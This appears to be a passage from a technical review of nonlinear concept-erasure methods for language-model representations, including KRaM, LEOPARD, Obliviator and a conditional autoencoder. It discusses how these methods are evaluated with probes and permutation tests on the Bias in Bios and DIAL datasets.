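Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, took an early step in this direction with a method called KRaM. It uses the rate-distortion function, which approximates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision ε. For n vectors of dimension d, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, this is

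$$R(Z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right)$$

Vectors that spread in many directions need more bits. KRaM trains a network to maximise

$$\sum_j R(Z_j)-\lambda\left|R(Z)-b\right|$$

where Z<sub>j</sub> contains the vectors of group j, the factor d/(nε²) stays the same for every group, and b is the rate of the original vectors. Each group spreads out while the space they share stays about the same size, so the groups have to overlap.

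Overlap in this sense is weaker than independence. Both terms depend only on the sums of squares and pairwise products of each group's coordinates. Flipping the sign of every vector in one group changes neither term, even though it can move that group to the other side of the origin, where a linear probe would separate it easily.

KRaM still did well in the tests in its own paper. On DIAL tweets, it lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting dialect from 87.7 to 54.0 percent and at predicting sentiment from 75.5 to 72.4 percent. The probe was a standard neural network from the scikit-learn library.

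The density-matching method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, called LEOPARD, compares whole distributions. It projects the vectors onto r dimensions and chooses the projection that minimises the squared MMD between the groups. With P = UUᵀ as the projection, the loss is

$$\gamma\left\|U^\top U-I\right\|^2+\sum_{i<j}MMD^2(P_i,P_j)$$

where P<sub>i</sub> is the distribution of group i after projection. The first term keeps the columns of U close to perpendicular and of unit length, and a final step rounds the result to an exact projection. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussians, with widths from one eighth to twice the average distance between vectors, which reduces the risk of missing differences at a scale that a single kernel would handle badly.

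The table shows results for gender in BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies. Accuracies are in percent, and chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%.

| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD | 150 | 82.1 | 75.5 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

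At 150 dimensions, running LEACE first lowered gender accuracy by 26 points. An MMD of exactly zero would imply equal means, but a small MMD can leave a difference in means that a classifier can easily detect. The projection did less well on DIAL, where a probe still predicted dialect with 57.2 percent accuracy when only 15 dimensions were left. KRaM reduced this to 53.7 percent and kept sentiment accuracy higher. A linear projection can only delete directions, so it has to delete many when the vectors encode the concept nonlinearly.

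*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) replaces the projection with a separate invertible map for each group. As with fair normalizing flows, the goal is to give all groups the same distribution while keeping all other information. The eraser predicts each person's group from the vector and applies the matching map, so the group doesn't have to be given. Saillenfest shows that errors in these predictions prevent the groups' distributions from matching exactly.

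For example, suppose the representation is one number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and with mean −1 in one group and 1 in the other. The maps add 1 for the first group and subtract 1 for the second. If the eraser had the group labels, both groups would end up with the same distribution, and the best probe's accuracy would fall from 84.1 percent to 50 percent. If it has to infer the group from the sign of the number, it applies the wrong map to 16 percent of each group, and the best probe's accuracy falls only to 63.6 percent. Further rounds of mapping may lower that accuracy, but the method works best when the concept can be predicted almost perfectly from the original vectors.

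### How Obliviator reduces dependence in rounds

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a sequence of small encoders. Let X be the original vectors, X<sub>i</sub> the input to round i, Z the encoder's output, C the concept and Y the task labels. The encoder in each round minimises

$$HSIC(Z,C)-\tau_x HSIC(Z,X)-\tau_i HSIC(Z,X_i)-\tau_y HSIC(Z,Y)$$

The first term measures what must be removed. The other terms reward the encoder for keeping information about the original vectors, the latest vectors and the task. If the developer has no task labels, the method leaves out the last term.

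A second step then finds smooth functions of the output, Z, that vary as closely as possible with X, X<sub>i</sub> and Y but have zero covariance with the concept. If the concept has two values, zero covariance means that the function has the same average in both groups. The best of these functions become the coordinates of the next round's input. The groups can still differ in ways other than their averages, so the next encoder continues to reduce HSIC.

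The rounds seem to be necessary. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with the same loss, using either one or four hidden layers, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first but then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

In a comparison on BERT vectors with five earlier methods, including INLP and KRaM, the full Obliviator method reached chance on all three datasets. The table shows how far above chance the best earlier method stayed, in percentage points.

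| Setting | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, with task labels | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Frozen BERT, without task labels | 12 | 9 | 8 |

For each method, Akbari and colleagues took the highest accuracy from ten probes: three training runs of a network with two hidden layers, and seven support vector machines with different Gaussian kernel settings. They continued the erasure until these probes were close to chance, so the probes were not entirely held out. As a further check, they tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers, which recovered less gender information than the original ten probes.

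### Why weak probes flatter an eraser

Two tests of KRaM on frozen BERT vectors of biographies gave very different results. After erasure, probes scored 2.9 points above chance in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* but at least 8 points above chance in Akbari and colleagues' comparison. Weaker probes may explain part of the difference, because *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used only scikit-learn networks trained for at most 20 passes through the data. Each team also trained its own copy of KRaM, which may explain some of it too.

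Akbari and colleagues found a clearer case when they tested their single encoder with four hidden layers. Their network probes scored at chance on its output, while a Gaussian-kernel machine reached about 80 percent. They then applied the second step of their method, which reduced the output's number of dimensions, and trained the networks again on the result. The networks now did about as well as the kernel machine. The reduction can't have added information about gender, so the original output must have contained it, and the networks had scored at chance because those vectors were hard to train on.

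A weak probe therefore lowers every score and also favours erasers that make the concept harder to decode over erasers that remove it, which can change which method looks best.

Akbari and colleagues suggest a second check: whether a flexible network can fit its own training data. Networks can often memorise labels, so failure to do so suggests that the groups overlap. During erasure, the training accuracy of their network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance along with its test accuracy. This supports their result but does not settle it, because a network can also fail to fit when it is poorly trained, as one did on Öztürk and colleagues' face vectors. Akbari and colleagues also caution that a good fit does not show that the groups are separate, since a flexible enough network can memorise almost any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space.

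### The cost to the task, and skewed samples

On biographies, Obliviator removed a lot of information about profession along with gender. Simai and colleagues compared methods at the level of erasure where classifiers predicted gender with about 56 percent accuracy. At that level, Obliviator lowered accuracy on profession from roughly 80 percent to about 56 percent without task labels and 61 percent with them. Simai and colleagues' own method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, so most of Obliviator's loss was avoidable.

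Erasure also slowed as the accuracy of gender prediction approached chance. On frozen BERT vectors and without task labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce that accuracy from 99.4 to 70 percent, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60 percent to chance.

The loss depends on the dataset and the language model. When given task labels, Obliviator hid dialect in both DIAL tasks with little loss in task performance. On biographies, it kept more information about profession in vectors from LLaMA and DeepSeek than in vectors from BERT, a less capable model. With task labels, profession accuracy on DeepSeek vectors fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that part of the conflict between erasure and usefulness comes from how a model stores the two kinds of information, not from a real-world link between them.

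A link between dialect and sentiment in the training sample can be just as damaging. Akbari and colleagues varied the shares of happy and sad tweets that were in African-American English, keeping the sum of the two shares at 100%, and ran Obliviator without task labels. The vectors came from DeepMoji, a network pre-trained on emojis. The table gives sentiment accuracy in percent.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Dialect accuracy at 65% | Dialect accuracy at 55% |
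|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

Hiding dialect lowered performance by less than one point in the balanced sample and by almost 15 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a biased estimate of dependence, because dialect and sentiment are more closely linked in the skewed sample than outside it.

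Even with a perfect estimate, the earlier 70 percent limit on sentiment accuracy would apply in a population with the 80 percent skew. But if the link is only an accident of sampling, the eraser removes useful information to hide a concept that can't be predicted from sentiment outside the sample.

### A conditional autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, in which an encoder compresses an input and a decoder reconstructs it. Simai and colleagues give the decoder the concept as a second input. With e for the encoder and d for the decoder, they minimise

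$$\mathbb{E}\left\|X-d(e(X),C)\right\|^2+\lambda\,HSIC(e(X),C)$$

The erased representation is the encoder's output, Z = e(X). Since the decoder already receives the concept as input, Z doesn't need to encode it. The first term trains the encoder to keep all other information, and the second trains it to remove the concept.

Reconstruction is a natural measure of what the encoder keeps. Because Z is computed from X, the information it carries about X splits into two parts:

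$$I(X;Z)=I(C;Z)+I(X;Z\mid C)$$

If Z is independent of C, the first part is zero, which leaves

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C)$$

The encoder can reduce only H(X | Z, C), the uncertainty about the vector that remains once both Z and the concept are known. It has no effect on H(X | C), the uncertainty when only the concept is known. If the decoder reconstructs every vector exactly, H(X | Z, C) is zero.

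Their theorem follows from this. Suppose an unknown process generates each vector from the concept C and some remaining content U, such that different combinations always produce different vectors, and suppose U and C are independent. If reconstruction is exact and Z is independent of C, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)=H(U)$$

and no other deterministic representation independent of C keeps more information about X. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness. The proof is for discrete variables, although the method runs on continuous vectors.

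The protection against probes comes entirely from the independence of Z and C, which the theorem assumes. Its other condition, exact reconstruction, ensures that the encoder loses nothing else. Simai and colleagues state that training uses finite samples and may not meet either condition. They also prove a bound for imperfect reconstruction, but it covers only how much of the remaining content survives, not how much leakage is possible when HSIC is small but not zero.

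The assumption that U and C are independent is also restrictive. It holds in the earlier example with four equally likely values but not in the one with unequal probabilities, where no deterministic encoder can meet both conditions. Real biographies are more like the second example, because profession is part of the remaining content and the proportions of men and women differ between professions. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealized and accept that it isn't possible to hide the concept and preserve all the remaining content when the two are linked.

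They tested this in a simulation. The remaining content was three independent normal variables, and the concept had four equally common values. The concept depended on the first variable to a degree α, from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully determined). A network probe's accuracy stayed at about 25 percent, the chance level, for every α. The two variables unrelated to the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually harder to recover as α rose. Breaking the assumption therefore removed useful information but did not cause detectable leakage. The simulation used only one kind of probe, and its content had three dimensions, far fewer than a language model's vectors would need.

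### Training details that affect the result

With a fixed kernel, an encoder could lower HSIC without removing any information, by shrinking its outputs. Suppose one group sits at −1 and the other at 1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared HSIC is 0.216. If the encoder divides every value by 100, the squared HSIC falls to 0.00005 because the kernel's value is now nearly the same for every pair of points, but a threshold at zero still separates the groups perfectly. Simai and colleagues prevent this by scaling every output vector to the same length and resetting the kernel width in each batch based on the distances between vectors. Obliviator also normalises its vectors.

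The same example may help explain why Obliviator loses task information. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC and mutual information can rank representations differently, because rescaling a representation changes its HSIC but not the information in it. An encoder trained for high HSIC with the original vectors may therefore favor information that the kernel detects well over keeping as much information as possible.

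Their encoder outputs 512 numbers and trains on batches of 16,384 vectors. The full similarity table for such a batch would have 268 million entries, so they approximate the kernel with random features, as Obliviator does. Exact tables gave similar results but took much longer.

Training time mattered more. On biographies, gender could be predicted with 60.4 percent accuracy after 200 passes through the data and 54.7 percent after 500, where chance was 53.7 percent. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 76.3 to 72.3 percent over the same period. Stopping training early can therefore leave substantial leakage even with the right objective.

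The results also varied between language models. With DeepSeek vectors, the method kept 76 percent accuracy on profession when gender accuracy was about 57 percent. With LLaMA vectors, Simai and colleagues report 81 percent accuracy on profession but about 63 percent on gender, 9 points above chance. For each setting, they trained five versions and reported the one with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage, so a developer who trains the method once should expect somewhat worse results.

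### Probes from three families

Simai and colleagues tested their BERT representations with a neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained each classifier from scratch and tried several starting points or settings. The table gives the accuracy in predicting the concept, in percent.

| Probe | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
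|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Gaussian-kernel machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On DIAL-Mention, leakage was 2.8 points with the network and 7.2 with the nearest-neighbour probe. Task accuracy was between 69 and 71 percent. Since the dialects are almost equally common, the nearest-neighbour probe's 57.3 percent accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.15 between their representations, apart from sampling error. The dialects were clearly still distinguishable, despite the HSIC penalty.

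The nearest-neighbour probe also detected the most leakage on the biographies, as theory would suggest for a penalty that mainly limits smooth functions. On DIAL-Sentiment, every probe's accuracy was within a point or so of what always guessing the majority group would give, but accuracy can miss information there because the groups are unequal in size.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks for dependence without training a classifier. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) describes the procedure for HSIC. An evaluator computes HSIC from held-out vectors and their concept labels, then shuffles the labels many times and recomputes it each time. Shuffling breaks any link between vectors and labels, so the recomputed values show how large HSIC tends to be by chance. At the 5 percent level, the test rejects independence if the original value exceeds roughly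 95 percent of the recomputed values.

If the vectors and labels are independent, the original order is equivalent to another random shuffle. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) uses this to prove that the rate of false rejections stays within the chosen level for any sample size and any number of shuffles. With a suitable kernel, the test also detects any fixed dependence once the sample is large enough.

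Simai and colleagues used 500 shuffles and ran the test on 20 separate subsamples of each size. The table shows how many times the test rejected independence.

| Representation | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either DIAL task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Erased, DIAL-Mention | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Erased, DIAL-Sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the erased vectors were independent of dialect, we would expect about one rejection in 20. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time, and ten or more practically never. The erased vectors therefore still depend on dialect in both tasks. On DIAL-Sentiment, the accuracy of three kinds of probe had hardly shown this dependence.

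The results at 1,000 examples are zero only because the samples were too small. Simai and colleagues say the remaining dependence takes thousands of examples to detect, which is true for this test but not for every attack. If a nearest-neighbour probe is right 57.3 percent of the time on DIAL-Mention, about 290 test examples are enough to distinguish it from chance. The probe was trained on a much larger set, but a real attacker could have one too.

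The test also measures the same quantity that the encoder was trained to minimise, with the same type of kernel, although it uses held-out data and exact similarities instead of random features. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) points out that the kernel determines how well such a test detects each kind of dependence in practice. If the encoder has removed the smooth differences that a Gaussian kernel detects easily but left finer ones, the test will need far more data to detect those that remain. A rejection is still strong evidence of dependence, but a failure to reject is weaker evidence of independence than it would be if the test used a different measure. A check with a narrower kernel, or one designed for a particular pattern, would be less closely tied to training.

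### Undoing an invertible edit

Simai and colleagues also used their decoder for steering, which means editing a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. To make a language model less toxic, they encoded its vector for a prompt, then decoded the result with the concept set to "non-toxic". They tested whether new probes could recover the prompt's original label from the edited vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Probes reached 86.8 percent on the unedited vectors, where chance is 50 percent.

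An attacker who knows an invertible edit can undo it before training a probe. MiMiC, for example, uses an affine map to match the means and covariances of the two groups. Probes were 71.3 percent accurate on its output, the lowest score among the four edits that Simai and colleagues tested. After they applied the inverse map, new probes reached 84.9 percent. An invertible map applied to every vector cannot change the best possible probe's accuracy, so the first probes had missed 13.6 points of achievable accuracy.

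Two simpler edits, mean matching and activation addition, did not hide the label from probes, which were at least 99 percent accurate whether or not the edits were undone first. Their accuracy was higher than on the unedited vectors, presumably because the edit applied to each vector depended on its label.

The autoencoder's edit has no inverse, because every vector passes through the 512-number representation. Its score stayed at 77.1 percent. It protected better than MiMiC against an attacker who knows the method, but it removed only about a quarter of the original leakage. Some of the remaining leakage may be unavoidable, because a prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4 percent accuracy, so an eraser that hid toxicity completely would also have to hide the topic.
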